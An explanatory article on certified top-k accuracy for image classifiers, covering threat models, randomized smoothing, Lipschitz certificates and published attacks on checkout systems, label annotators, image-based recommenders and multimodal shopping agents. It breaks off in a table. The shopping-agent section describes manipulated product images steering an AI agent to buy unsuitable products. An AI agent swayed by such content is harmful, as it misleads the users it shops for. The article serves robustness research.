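# Certified top-k accuracy for image systems that return several candidates

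## What does it mean to certify a top-k prediction?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and scores every label on a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection on which most researchers in this field test their methods, has 1,000 labels. The top-1 prediction is the label with the highest score, and the top-k prediction is the k labels with the highest scores, where the operator chooses k. With k = 5, a photograph of a beagle might return beagle, basset, bloodhound, English foxhound and Walker hound. A certificate for a top-k prediction is a proof that a correct label stays in it no matter how an attacker alters the image within a stated limit.

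### One correct label or several

The practice of grading a list of five guesses comes largely from the ImageNet competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much, so each image has one label even if it shows several objects. An image labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and an algorithm cannot tell which of the two the label names. The organisers therefore let each algorithm name up to five objects per image and accepted the answer if one of them matched the label.

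Top-k prediction is still multi-class classification, in which each image has one correct label. In multi-label classification, an image can have several. Many ImageNet images fit the multi-label description better. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) shows an image labeled "ox" in which a barn and a fence are also visible; a model that answers "barn" is marked wrong. Missing labels of this sort explained up to 60% of the top-1 errors in that analysis.

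*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) gives disease detection and retail checkout as uses of multi-label classification. The simplest design trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, then returns either the k labels with the best scores or every label above a threshold. This design ignores relationships between labels, such as the tendency of a computer mouse and a keyboard to appear together, which later designs exploit. When an image has only one correct label, the proof concerns whether that label is on the list, but when it has several, the useful quantity is how many of them provably remain there, which Jia and colleagues call the certified intersection size.

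### What the attacker may do

An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to the input to alter the output. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker may make. Researchers usually also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network, its weights and the defence, but not the random numbers the defence will draw.

The best-studied limit for top-k certificates uses the l2 norm, which is the ordinary length of the perturbation. Put every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, take the difference between the altered and the original value at each place, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

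‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

Papers often report results at a limit of 0.5, which is about 127 steps on the more familiar brightness scale of 0 to 255. The attacker may concentrate the change in one place or spread it across the image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives equivalents for a length of 1.0. Halving them shows that a limit of 0.5 allows a change of about 127 steps to one pixel, 40 to each of ten pixels, 12 to each of a hundred, or 4 to each of a thousand. A thousand pixels is 2% of an image 224 pixels square, the usual size for ImageNet models. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in such an image (three colour values per pixel), each number changes by a third of a step. That is too small to see, and an ordinary image file could not record it because it stores only whole steps.

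Much of the wider literature uses the l∞ norm instead, which caps the change to any single value but lets the attacker change all of them. The standard cap is 8 steps out of 255. Changing every value in a 224×224-pixel image by that much produces a perturbation with an l2 length of about 12, which is 24 times the limit of 0.5, so 0.5 is a tight limit for large images.

The l0 norm counts altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that a limit on this count is easy to interpret and that an attacker can make such changes in the physical world. A limit of five allows an attacker to change any five pixels to any colours. An l2 certificate at 0.5 does not cover turning even a single pixel from black to white, which has an l2 length of about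 1.7.

In a patch attack the altered pixels all lie in one region. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) made the idea famous with a printed sticker: placed on a table, it led a classifier to label the photographed scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, write the attacked image as

x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ x″

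where x is the original, x″ is any image at all, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and P is a mask with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere. Outside the patch the image stays as it was; inside, the attacker has a free hand. A square patch 32 pixels wide covers 1,024 pixels, far more than the handful in a typical l0 limit, but the attacker cannot scatter them. The defender does not know where the patch will land, so a proof has to cover every position.

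### Why surviving attacks is weaker than a proof

Most attacks use the gradient. They compute how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, change the image slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat. A defence can therefore look strong only because it makes the gradient useless, even though harmful perturbations still exist and a better search could find them.

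Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that came without proofs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine such defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on broken gradients, and the team circumvented six of those completely and one partially, within the threat models the designers had chosen. For defences that clean the image with a filter before classifying it, they ran the filter normally in the forward direction but computed the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. An attack built around the details of a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more defences, whose designers had all tried adaptive attacks themselves.

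A more recent case shows how unreliable the measurements can be. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), processes an image at several noisy resolutions and combines the answers of several layers of the network. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and 48% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), both at the l∞ limit of 8 steps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the original attack on a modified model in which every image was certain to have an adversarial neighbour. The attack found one only 60% of the time. They then replaced the combining step, which hid the gradient, with a plain average, attacked this simplified model while averaging over its randomness, and tried the resulting images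 on the real defence. With a few further refinements, accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

Those are corrected figures. An earlier version of the attack had reported accuracy near zero, which *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8 steps from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total could reach 160 steps. The attackers acknowledged the mistake. Fort also gives a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. Published estimates for that dataset fell from 48% to near zero, then rose to 14% or 20%, depending on the attack, how carefully it was implemented, and the version of the defence.

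An attack that stays within the threat model gives an upper bound on a defence's accuracy, since another attack may succeed where this one failed. As Athalye and colleagues point out, an attacker needs to find only one successful attack, while a defender must show that none exists. A certificate gives a lower bound because it covers every image in the threat model, including those that no attack has produced. Most certification methods are also conservative and may fail to certify an image even when no permitted perturbation could make its prediction wrong. The true accuracy under the worst attack lies between the two bounds.

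Unproven defences can still be useful. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, has held up under adaptive attacks for years. But it has no guarantee, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scale, proof and practical robustness against the range of attacks that deployed systems face.

A certificate shares one assumption with the attack literature, that the correct label stays correct after the perturbation. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes to choose from. The audience mostly agreed with the fooled model, for example that an image of a house now showed a road. Two images and a restricted choice are weak evidence, but they suggest that the assumption can fail on some images at 8 steps.

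### Certified radius and certified top-k accuracy

A certified radius applies to one image and one label. It is the size of perturbation up to which the proof holds, measured in the threat model's unit, which is a length for l2 and a number of pixels for l0. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) defines certified top-k accuracy at a radius r as the share of test images whose correct label has a certified radius of at least r.

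Five invented images show how the count works. The radii are measured in the l2 norm, and "none" means the method could not place the correct label on the list even without an attack.

| Image | Correct label | Certified radius, k = 1 | Certified radius, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | beagle | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| B | teapot | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| C | strawberry | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| D | violin | none (ranked second) | 0.30 |
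| E | ox | none (ranked sixth) | none |

At r = 0.5 and k = 1, only images A and B reach the required radius, so certified top-1 accuracy is 2/5, or 40%. With k = 3, image C also reaches it, so certified top-3 accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. An attacker might push "strawberry" out of first place within that limit, but cannot push it out of the top three. At r = 0, top-1 and top-3 accuracy are 60% and 80%, the same as without any attack. At r = 1.0, they drop to 0% and 20%.

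A certified accuracy can only be interpreted if the perturbation limit r, the number of candidates k and the threat model are stated. In 2019, Jia and colleagues reported certified accuracies on ImageNet of 46.6% for k = 1, 57.8% for k = 3 and 62.8% for k = 5, all at an l2 limit of 0.5. They used a ResNet-50, a network design from the mid-2010s.

The certificate guarantees that one given label stays on the list, though the other labels and the order may change. A test set comes with its correct labels, but on a new image the operator can only compute a radius for every label on the list and cannot tell from the radii which label is correct.

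### Randomized smoothing in words

Proving anything directly about a large neural network is hard because its scores depend on the pixels in a complicated way. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. It makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, and has the network (the base model) name one label per copy. The share of copies that receive a given label estimates that label's probability. The smoothed classifier returns the most probable label or, for a top-k prediction, the k most probable labels.

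The proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the attacked one. Cohen and colleagues write that the noise can "drown out" the small adversarial change. If the noise typically shifts each pixel value by 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, its total length on a 224-pixel colour image is almost 400 times that of the attacker's change, which is 0.5. The two sets of noisy copies overlap, and the amount of overlap limits how much any label's probability can differ between them, whatever the network. At this noise level, a label with a probability of 90% on the original image keeps at least 61% on the attacked one, so it stays first because it still has more than half the probability.

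A longer list makes the condition easier to meet. A label with more than a quarter of the copies is certain to be among the top three, because if three other labels each had at least as many, the four shares would add up to more than 100%. This is why the radii in the table are larger for k = 3 than for k = 1.

Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a real network, so the method estimates them by sampling and allows for sampling error. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to certify a radius and accepted at most a 0.1% chance that the radius was wrong. If the counts are too close to support a conclusion, the procedure abstains. Ordinary prediction needs fewer copies, but with only 100 it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images. More noise allows larger radii but reduces accuracy, since the network has to recognise objects through it. The certificate applies only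 to the smoothed classifier, so an operator who runs the bare network on clean images to save time has no guarantee.

This kind of noise suits the l2 limit. Randomized ablation works better against an l0 attacker. Each copy keeps a small random subset of the pixels and blanks the rest, so if the attacker has changed five pixels out of 50,176, most copies contain none of them. For patches, the defences that Zhou and colleagues study run the base model on a fixed set of partial views, such as vertical strips of the image, and count the labels it gives them. A patch of known size can touch only a limited number of strips. Because the method examines every strip instead of a random sample, its guarantee has no failure probability.

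## Which systems return several candidates, and what have image attacks done to them?

After a system returns a list of candidates, a person or another program uses it. A shopper taps one of the pictures, a doctor rules out two of the five diseases, or a program files a photograph under every tag it receives. The damage an attack does depends on how the list is used and on who supplied the image.

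### Who reads the list

| Use | Who reads the list | If the correct candidate is missing | If a wrong candidate is planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-to-product search | A shopper | The shopper searches again or buys something else, and the seller loses a sale | The shopper buys a counterfeit |
| Identifying herbs or species | An app user who often knows little about plants | The user settles for a wrong name | The user may eat or handle something poisonous |
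| Possible diagnoses | A clinician | Nobody tests for the disease | The patient has needless tests or treatment |
| Cloud image labelling | The customer's software | A filter that looks for weapons, say, lets the image through | The software blocks a harmless image |
| Automatic tagging | A search index, and later the people who search it | Nobody who searches for that tag finds the picture | The picture turns up in unrelated searches |
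| Recommendation from item images | A shopper or viewer | A suitable item goes unseen | An item takes a place it did not earn |

Zhou and colleagues give two examples of systems that return k labels. Shopping apps match a photo to products, where the danger is counterfeit goods at the top of the list, and Chinese medicine apps match a photo to herbs, where the danger is toxic ones. The herb case is worse because someone trying to identify an unknown root is less able to spot a bad match than a shopper who knows roughly what the lamp she photographed looks like. Wildlife apps such as iNaturalist also offer several species for the user to choose from.

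Software rejects a bad match only if someone has programmed it to. The cloud image-labeling services Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition return each label with a confidence score and let the caller set a maximum number of labels. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021) note in *TkML-AP* that image annotation systems with large vocabularies often return a fixed number of top labels. The alternative, a score threshold, is hard to set well.

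An attacker also needs access to the image, which is much easier to get in some uses than in others. Merchants who supply pictures of their own goods and people who upload photographs to a tagging service can change every pixel in the file. In photo-to-product search, the customer takes the picture and has no reason to sabotage it, so an attacker must change the object in front of the camera, for instance with a sticker. At an automatic checkout, the customer may be the attacker, since a recognition error can cause an expensive item to be charged as a cheap one. Medical images come from a clinic's own scanner, and altering them would normally require access to the clinic's systems.

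### A dropped candidate stays dropped

Comparing a query carefully with every item in a large catalogue takes too long, so many systems work in two stages. Candidate generation uses a fast model to cut the catalogue to a short list. Re-ranking then uses a slower model, or a person, to order the list or choose from it. *Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) bases its experiments on a two-stage recommender because industry uses such systems.

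The second stage sees only the short list. If the correct candidate is not on it, no amount of skill in re-ranking will bring it back. Recall is the share of queries whose correct candidate reaches the list, and overall success is a product:

overall success = recall × share of those lists from which the second stage picks correctly

Suppose that recall is 0.90 without an attack and that the second stage picks correctly 95% of the time when it has the chance.

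| Situation | Recall | Second stage correct | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Attack on the first stage | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Same attack, flawless second stage | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Attack on the second stage only | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The attack on the first stage lowers accuracy by 28.5 percentage points, and a perfect second stage would recover only three of them. The attack in the last row has the same result for a different reason. The correct candidate is on the list as often as before, but the attacker has made a wrong one look better.

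The example simplifies by holding the second stage at 95% while the first is attacked. The real figure could be higher if the images whose correct label stays on the list are the easy ones, or lower if the attacker has filled the list with plausible decoys. People can also look beyond the list in ways that software usually can't. A shopper can type the product's name, and a clinician can think of a disease that the system did not suggest.

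### Stickers on products

The best evidence from live services is a test reported in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers aimed to make one printed patch that would prevent a system from recognizing almost any product. They built a starting pattern from textures in photographs that were hard for a network to classify, then refined it on synthetic images that showed what the network treated as typical of each class.

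They first tested the patch digitally on a set of grocery photographs with 200 product categories. It covered about 0.4% of each image. On the ResNet-152 network for which they had designed it, top-1 accuracy fell to 5.4%, while three earlier kinds of patch left it between 20% and 39%. They then applied the same patch to networks that had played no part in its design:

| Network | Top-1 accuracy with patch | Top-3 | Top-5 |
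|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.7% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| AlexNet | 31.7% | 50.9% | 60.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 22.2% | 51.3% | 60.3% |

A longer list helps. On ResNet-101 the correct product came first in only 22% of the photographs, but it was among the first five in 60%. A shopper who looks at five candidates would therefore find it in many cases where a till that acts on the first answer would go wrong. The product was missing from the top five in the other 40%, so the recall of 0.60 in the worked example is realistic for a network under this attack. The result depends heavily on the network, though, and the patch hardly affected the top five on VGG-16. All of these networks were designed between 2012 and 2015.

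For the live test, Liu and colleagues photographed four products from five angles and four distances, taking 80 pictures in total. The image recognition systems of Taobao and JD, two of the world's largest shopping platforms, ranked the right answer first for 100% and 95% of the pictures respectively. They then printed their patches on an office laser printer, stuck them on the products and photographed them again. Top-1 accuracy fell to 56.25% on Taobao and 55% on JD. The errors included identifying a carton of milk as decorations and a plastic cup as aluminium foil. In a further test with four products from outside the 200 categories, Taobao recognised 65.6% of 64 pictures.

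These are large drops for attackers who knew nothing about the platforms' networks. But four products are a small sample, and twenty pictures of the same carton are not independent trials. The live test also had no reported result for a plain sticker of the same size, so some of the loss may come from covering part of the packaging. Both platforms have had six years to change their models, so the results may no longer hold.

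More importantly for a top-k system, the live figures cover only the first answer. Zhou and colleagues reproduce two of the attacked photographs with the platforms' responses. The correct answer fell to second place in the Taobao example, where a shopper would probably still see it, and out of the top two in the JD example. Two examples are too few to estimate a rate, and the top-3 and top-5 rates come only from the laboratory networks.

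### Clearing a list of labels, and filling it

A patch designed to change a model's first answer may leave the correct label in second or third place. Hu and colleagues designed an attack against the whole list, assuming a white-box attacker. They tested two annotation models, one on PASCAL VOC 2012 (20 labels, averaging 1.43 correct ones per image) and one on MS COCO 2014 (80 labels, averaging 3.67). They used 1,000 images from each dataset, all of which the model handled correctly.

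The attack looks for the smallest change z to an image x that satisfies

max over correct labels j of f_j(x + z) ≤ f_[k+1](x + z)

where f_j is the score of label j and f_[k+1] is the score in position k + 1. If even the best-scoring correct label does no better than position k + 1, the list holds only wrong labels. By the team's own measure the attack succeeded on 98.3% to 99.6% of the VOC images and on all the COCO images, for lists of three, five and ten.

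Longer lists gave little protection. Going from three labels to ten increased the average size of the perturbation by 24% on VOC and 20% on COCO. List length mattered far more when the attacker had prepared for a shorter list. When the attacker had prepared for three labels and the system returned five, the success rate dropped to 3.6% on VOC and 26.5% on COCO; with ten labels it was 0.3% and 3.9%. Keeping the list length secret would not be a good defence for long, because an attacker who is unsure of k can prepare for ten, and an image that has lost every correct label from its top ten has also lost them from its top three.

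The success rate on COCO also counts partial removals, as Su, Wu and Zhu (2024) point out in *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting*. If the correct labels are 2, 3 and 4 and the attacked model returns 1, 2 and 3, the attack counts as a complete success even though two correct labels remain. The search also stops as soon as the measure is satisfied, so it does not go on to remove the rest. This matters less on VOC, where most images have a single correct label. On COCO, a rate of 100% means that the attack damaged every list, but some correct labels may have remained.

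Some labels are also harder to remove than others. Su and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "person", "motorbike" and "boat". An attack that gave the three labels equal weight removed only "boat", pushing it below the threshold for a positive answer. When the attack gave less weight to "person", it removed both "motorbike" and "boat". It is therefore normal for an attack to remove only some of an image's correct labels when it has several.

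Hu and colleagues also tried a single fixed pattern that an attacker could add to any image. They computed it from 3,000 COCO images and tested it on 1,000 others, where it succeeded on 86.5% when the list held one candidate and 80.5% when it held three. An attacker who uploads thousands of images could reuse the pattern instead of computing a new one for each.

Planting particular labels is harder than removing the correct ones. In the targeted version of the attack, the attacker chooses k wrong labels and tries to make them fill the list:

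| Wrong labels chosen | VOC, k = 3 | VOC, k = 10 | COCO, k = 3 | COCO, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the model already scored highest | 96.6% | 86.4% | 100% | 99.8% |
| At random | 89.8% | 76.4% | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| Those the model scored lowest | 75.8% | 57.0% | 91.4% | 73.1% |

An attacker has more places to fill in a list of ten than in a shorter list, and implausible labels are harder to insert than plausible ones. Even so, more than half of the attacks succeeded in the hardest setting.

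In an ordered top-k attack, the attacker chooses the order of the planted labels as well as the labels themselves. *When Measures are Unreliable*, a 2023 paper by Sun, Xu and colleagues, describes an earlier method of this kind, CWᵏ, for images with one correct label. Order matters when people favour the top of the list. For example, a shopper who sees a counterfeit first and the real product fifth is worse off than one who sees them the other way round.

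To make their attack less noticeable, Sun and colleagues removed chosen labels and pushed other correct labels up to fill the empty places. An attack that clears a whole list is easy to notice because the model suddenly performs far worse than usual. Under their attack, an image of a cat on a table beside a chair would lose the label "cat" but keep "table" and "chair".

They measured the side effects with precision at k, the share of the k returned labels that are correct. On COCO, with lists of five, they removed the chosen label from the "person" group in every attacked image, and precision fell by 0.08, or about 0.4 correct labels per list. Hu and colleagues' method, set to remove the same labels, reduced precision by 0.49, or about 2.5 correct labels per list. An operator who monitored only average precision would probably miss the smaller drop and notice the larger one.

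The attack was much easier to notice when the team removed two randomly chosen labels from each image, because precision fell by 0.22, or about one correct label per list. The choice of images also favoured the attack. Sun and colleagues used only images with at least k correct labels left after the removals, so the "person" test at k = 5 needed at least six correct labels per image, well above the COCO average. A photograph with only three correct labels has no spare one to replace a removed label. Precision can be computed only when somebody has recorded the correct labels. Nobody has done this for ordinary uploads, so even the two-label attack would not show up in this measure there.

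With 80 labels there are about 10²⁴ possible sets of labels to attack, far too many to try one by one. *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021) treats the search for the largest set that a limited perturbation can flip as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. It uses a greedy search instead, which adds one label at a time, keeps those that take little perturbation to flip, and may miss the largest set.

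### Promoting an item through its picture

A recommender predicts what each user will like and has no correct label to protect. It relies mostly on records of earlier clicks and purchases. A new item has no such record (the "cold start" problem), so some systems use its picture instead. They convert the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its appearance, and compare this with data about the user.

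The simplest of the three recommenders that Liu and Larson attacked uses image retrieval. It averages the squared distances between the embedding of the new item's picture and the embeddings of the items the user has already chosen, and ranks the new item higher when this average is smaller. A merchant who changes her picture so that its embedding moves closer to those of popular items gains rank without changing the product. The other two recommenders add learned user preferences, but the picture still directly affects the score.

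Liu and Larson defined three attackers. The first is an insider who knows the user data the platform stores. They call this attacker unrealistic but useful as an upper limit. The second knows the network that produces the embeddings, which is often public, and at least one item that sells well. The third knows only the market. In their printed example of the insider attack, a pair of men's slippers ranks much higher in one user's list with the altered picture than with the original. The usual defences, including image compression and AMR, a form of adversarial training for recommenders, did not remove the danger.

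Their set-up corresponds to the last row of the worked example. The first stage chooses its candidates from purchase records alone, and the platform then adds the new item directly to the list so that it can begin to collect clicks. The altered picture therefore skips the first stage and only has to beat the other candidates in the second, and those were already a good match for the user.

*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) also found that such attacks are stronger when the attacker knows something about the users. Its attacker cannot see inside the recommender. The promoted item reached more of the targeted users when the attacker knew one item they had all chosen before, even without knowing who they were.

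All this work leaves out the re-encoding that platforms routinely apply to uploads. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, simulated a short-video platform's processing with video compression, rescaling, random cropping and JPEG compression of the images. They measured reach, the share of targeted users who have the video among their top 500. An invisible pixel attack with full knowledge of the model achieved a reach of 91.5% before this processing and 0.6% after it.

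Visible edits survived. The team searched over changes any creator can make, such as a caption on the cover image, a sticker, different colours, a crop and three extra hashtags. They measured the gain in percentile points, so a gain of 32 means a video climbs past about a third of the catalogue.

| Model that reads the content | Gain from the best edits found | Gain from the same search with random words | Reach, before and after the edits |
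|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.3 | 26.3 | 1.1% → 17.0% |
| SigLIP | 32.0 | 25.7 | 1.5% → 15.2% |
| Hybrid | 19.3 | 12.2 | 1.7% → 7.9% |

CLIP and SigLIP encode images and text in one shared space, so they are also commonly used to search images by text. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that CLIP treats written words in a picture as visual concepts, which may be why captions work so well. They were surprised by how little the words' meaning mattered. Random words produced most of the gain, and the gain was almost as large for users outside the targeted group as for those inside it. Their search mostly found edits that the model scores too highly for all users.

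Part of this effect comes from text. Cover text and title hashtags gained 15 to 20 points each, though the full attack still gained 29.6 points when the team masked the text on the cover. The attacker could also query the scores of a sample of users 200 times, which real creators can rarely do. An attacker who made no queries and chose the edits on a substitute model still gained 24.0 points.

The result for invisible changes seems to contradict Liu and Larson, who found compression insufficient. But the two studies used different recommenders, and the simulated video platform did much more to the image than compress it. An adaptive attack designed for this processing might also do better than 0.6%. Still, a figure measured on untouched image files may be a poor guide to results on a platform that re-encodes them.

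The AMR defence appeared to work, reducing the attack's gain from 29.2 points to 2.4, but it also lowered the recommender's ranking quality by 36%. When Wang and colleagues then tried captions, keywords and fonts that the earlier attack had not used, the gain against AMR was 18.9 points, slightly more than against the undefended model. A model that used only the video itself, and not its cover or title, was unaffected by these edits. It ranked new videos better than the undefended model did, but established ones much worse.

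### Shopping assistants that choose for the user

A multimodal shopping agent reads a page of products, including the pictures, and picks one for the user. The user, who knows what they want, no longer checks the list before the choice is made. Research on attacks against these agents is recent. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) combines small changes to every pixel of a product image, within an l∞ limit, with a rewritten description. The rewriting may not introduce false claims, so that both parts of the attack look like ordinary marketing. The attacker sees only the agent's final responses.

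In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), the attacker has the more specific goal of making the agent buy an expensive product that does not meet the user's criteria. The attacker is a merchant who controls only her own product's image, but she knows the page's layout or has a screenshot of it. For this reason, the paper calls its setting a controlled benchmark and disclaims any general conclusion about live deployments. A platform that varies its layout between users or re-encodes its images would make her task harder.

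In both designs, the attack influences which product is chosen, so it can succeed even if the product the user wanted stays on the page.

### Harm in actual use

All of these attacks ran on laboratory models or simulated platforms, except the test of patched products on Taobao and JD. That test used the researchers' own photographs, and nobody bought the wrong product because of it. It shows that a printed sticker could mislead two commercial services in 2020, but not that anyone has used one to sell counterfeits.

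Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that attacks on multi-label systems are widespread in practice. Their first example is stalkerware, spying software that hides its worst functions from a detector but leaves milder ones, such as location tracking, visible so that it can pass for a parental control. This is the same strategy as removing "cat" and leaving "table", but the input is program code. In their second example, which does involve images, advertisers hide spam in a picture whose remaining content is harmless, and the system that checks recommended images recognises only the harmless part. They cite sources for both examples but give no count of incidents or losses.

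The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none exist. A product that ranks higher because of an altered picture looks much like one that people want, and a photograph with a missing tag doesn't appear in a search. To detect either, an operator would have to know what the list should have contained.

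## Which guarantee does each use need?

Most certified defences prove that a model's first answer does not change. Many uses need only a weaker guarantee, because a list can still be useful after its first answer has changed. Others need a stronger one, because a proof about the first answer does not stop an attacker from changing the rest of the list.

### What top-1 certification does not count

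A top-1 certificate guarantees that the correct label stays first under every permitted change within the certified radius. The label therefore also stays in every longer list, such as the top three or top five, at that radius, as long as the same scores produce both rankings.

An image can have a top-k certificate without having a top-1 certificate. The threat model includes the unaltered image, so if the correct label ranks second there, no top-1 certificate can exist at any radius, though a top-2 certificate may. In the earlier table of invented images, the violin ranked second and the strawberry ranked first by a narrow lead. At a limit of 0.3, neither image is certified under a top-1 evaluation, but a shopper who sees three candidates is guaranteed to see the right one in both cases.

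Real models show the same gap. In the ImageNet results of Jia and colleagues, about a quarter of the images with a top-5 certificate have no top-1 certificate at the same perturbation limit. Counting five answers instead of one doesn't make the model safer. The top-5 figure is relevant only if whoever reads the list can pick out the right candidate.

### Five guarantees

Let x be the original image and x′ any image the attacker may produce from it, including x itself. Let T_k(x′) be the set of the k highest-scoring labels for x′, and C the set of correct labels.

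| Guarantee | Condition that must hold for every permitted x′ |
|---|---|
| Inclusion of the correct label y | y ∈ T_k(x′) |
| Retention of at least e correct labels | C ∩ T_k(x′) has at least e members |
| Exclusion of a harmful label h | h ∉ T_k(x′) |
| Set stability | T_k(x′) = T_k(x) |
| Order stability | Each of the positions 1 to k holds the same label on x′ as on x |

Zhou and colleagues use the inclusion condition for patch attacks and call an image that meets it "k-certified". Retention is the same as inclusion when an image has one correct label and e = 1.

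Order stability implies set stability for the full list and every shorter one. Conversely, if the top one, the top two and so on up to the top k all keep their members, the order of the list cannot have changed. Set stability implies inclusion of every label now on the list and exclusion of every other label. Since the list always has k places, proving that all k current members stay also proves set stability.

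The other implications one might expect all fail:

| Guarantee that holds | What does not follow | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion in the top 2 | Inclusion in the top 1 | The correct label, "violin", always ranks second |
| Inclusion of "beagle" | Set stability | {beagle, basset} becomes {beagle, bloodhound} |
| Inclusion of "ginseng" | Exclusion of "pokeweed" | {ginseng, carrot} becomes {ginseng, pokeweed} |
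| Exclusion of "pokeweed" | Inclusion of "ginseng" | {ginseng, carrot} becomes {carrot, parsnip} |
| Retention of one of "person" and "boat" | Inclusion of either | One attack leaves {person, car}, another leaves {boat, car} |
| Inclusion of "person" | Retention of both "person" and "boat" | {person, boat} becomes {person, car} |
| Set stability | Order stability | "beagle, basset" becomes "basset, beagle" |
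| Set or order stability | Inclusion of the correct label | A photograph of an ox always returns "barn, fence" |

The last row applies to any proof that only compares a model with itself. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that is confidently wrong about an image can be certified to stay confidently wrong on nearby images. Unlike inclusion and retention, stability does not refer to the correct answer, so it is a weaker guarantee for the user but easier to check on an unlabelled image.

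Lengthening the list also makes it easier to prove that a label is included and harder to prove that one is excluded. A label certain to be in the top three is also certain to be in the top five, but excluding a label from the top five requires ruling out two more positions than excluding it from the top three.

### Guarantees matched to uses

| Use | Guarantee it needs | What the attacker can still do |
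|---|---|---|
| Product search in which a shopper chooses | Inclusion of the right product | Reorder the list and change the other products |
| Possible diagnoses for a clinician | Inclusion of the patient's disease, or retention if there are several | Add diseases that lead to needless tests |
| Automatic tagging | Retention of at least e correct tags | Choose which correct tags disappear, and add wrong ones |
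| Herb identification | Inclusion of the right herb and exclusion of dangerous wrong answers | Reorder the list and change its harmless wrong answers |
| Product search where counterfeits are a risk | Inclusion of the real product and exclusion of the fakes | Reorder the genuine products |
| A program that takes the first result | A top-1 certificate for the right answer, or order stability if it uses several positions | With a top-1 certificate, change everything below first place |
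| A short list for a second model to re-rank | Inclusion of the right candidate | Mislead the second model |
| Recommendation, where no answer is correct | Exclusion of the promoted item, or set stability | Change the order |

When an app identifies herbs, the dangerous answer depends on the plant in the photograph. If a user photographs ginseng, the app should not offer a poisonous root. If she photographs the poisonous root, the list must include its name and exclude "ginseng". A fixed blacklist of toxic herbs would fail in the second case because it would remove the correct name.

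A platform can't ask for a proof about a counterfeit listing it hasn't identified, and it would delete any listing it knew was fake. It could try to exclude a wider category, such as every listing from an unverified seller, or use set stability, which keeps out everything that was not on the original list, but neither helps if the counterfeit was already on that list.

A program that acts only on the first result doesn't need the whole order to be stable. Order stability suits an interface where each position matters, for instance because most people tap one of the top two results. But it has to come with evidence that the original order was right, because a wrong order can also be stable.

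### Proving a guarantee from the gaps between scores

Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain such proofs. Another starts from a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input moves. Suppose that the gap between the scores of labels j and i changes by at most K_ji for each unit of perturbation length. An attacker with a limit of ε can then close the gap by at most εK_ji. If

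f_j(x) − f_i(x) > ε K_ji

label i cannot overtake label j, whatever the attacker does within the limit.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, set out the calculation for a simple network. It finds the largest factor by which the weights of each layer except the last can stretch any vector, and multiplies these factors together. The usual step between layers replaces negative numbers with zero, which never increases a difference, so it needs no factor. The calculation then multiplies the product by the length of the difference between the last layer's rows of weights for j and i. The constants depend only on the network, so the operator computes them once, and certifying an image then takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction.

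When every pair of labels has the same constant K, each guarantee comes down to a single gap. Write s_1, s_2 and so on for the scores from highest to lowest. The certified radius is the gap divided by K:

| Guarantee | Gap to divide by K |
|---|---|
| Inclusion of y | Score of y minus the k-th highest score among the other labels |
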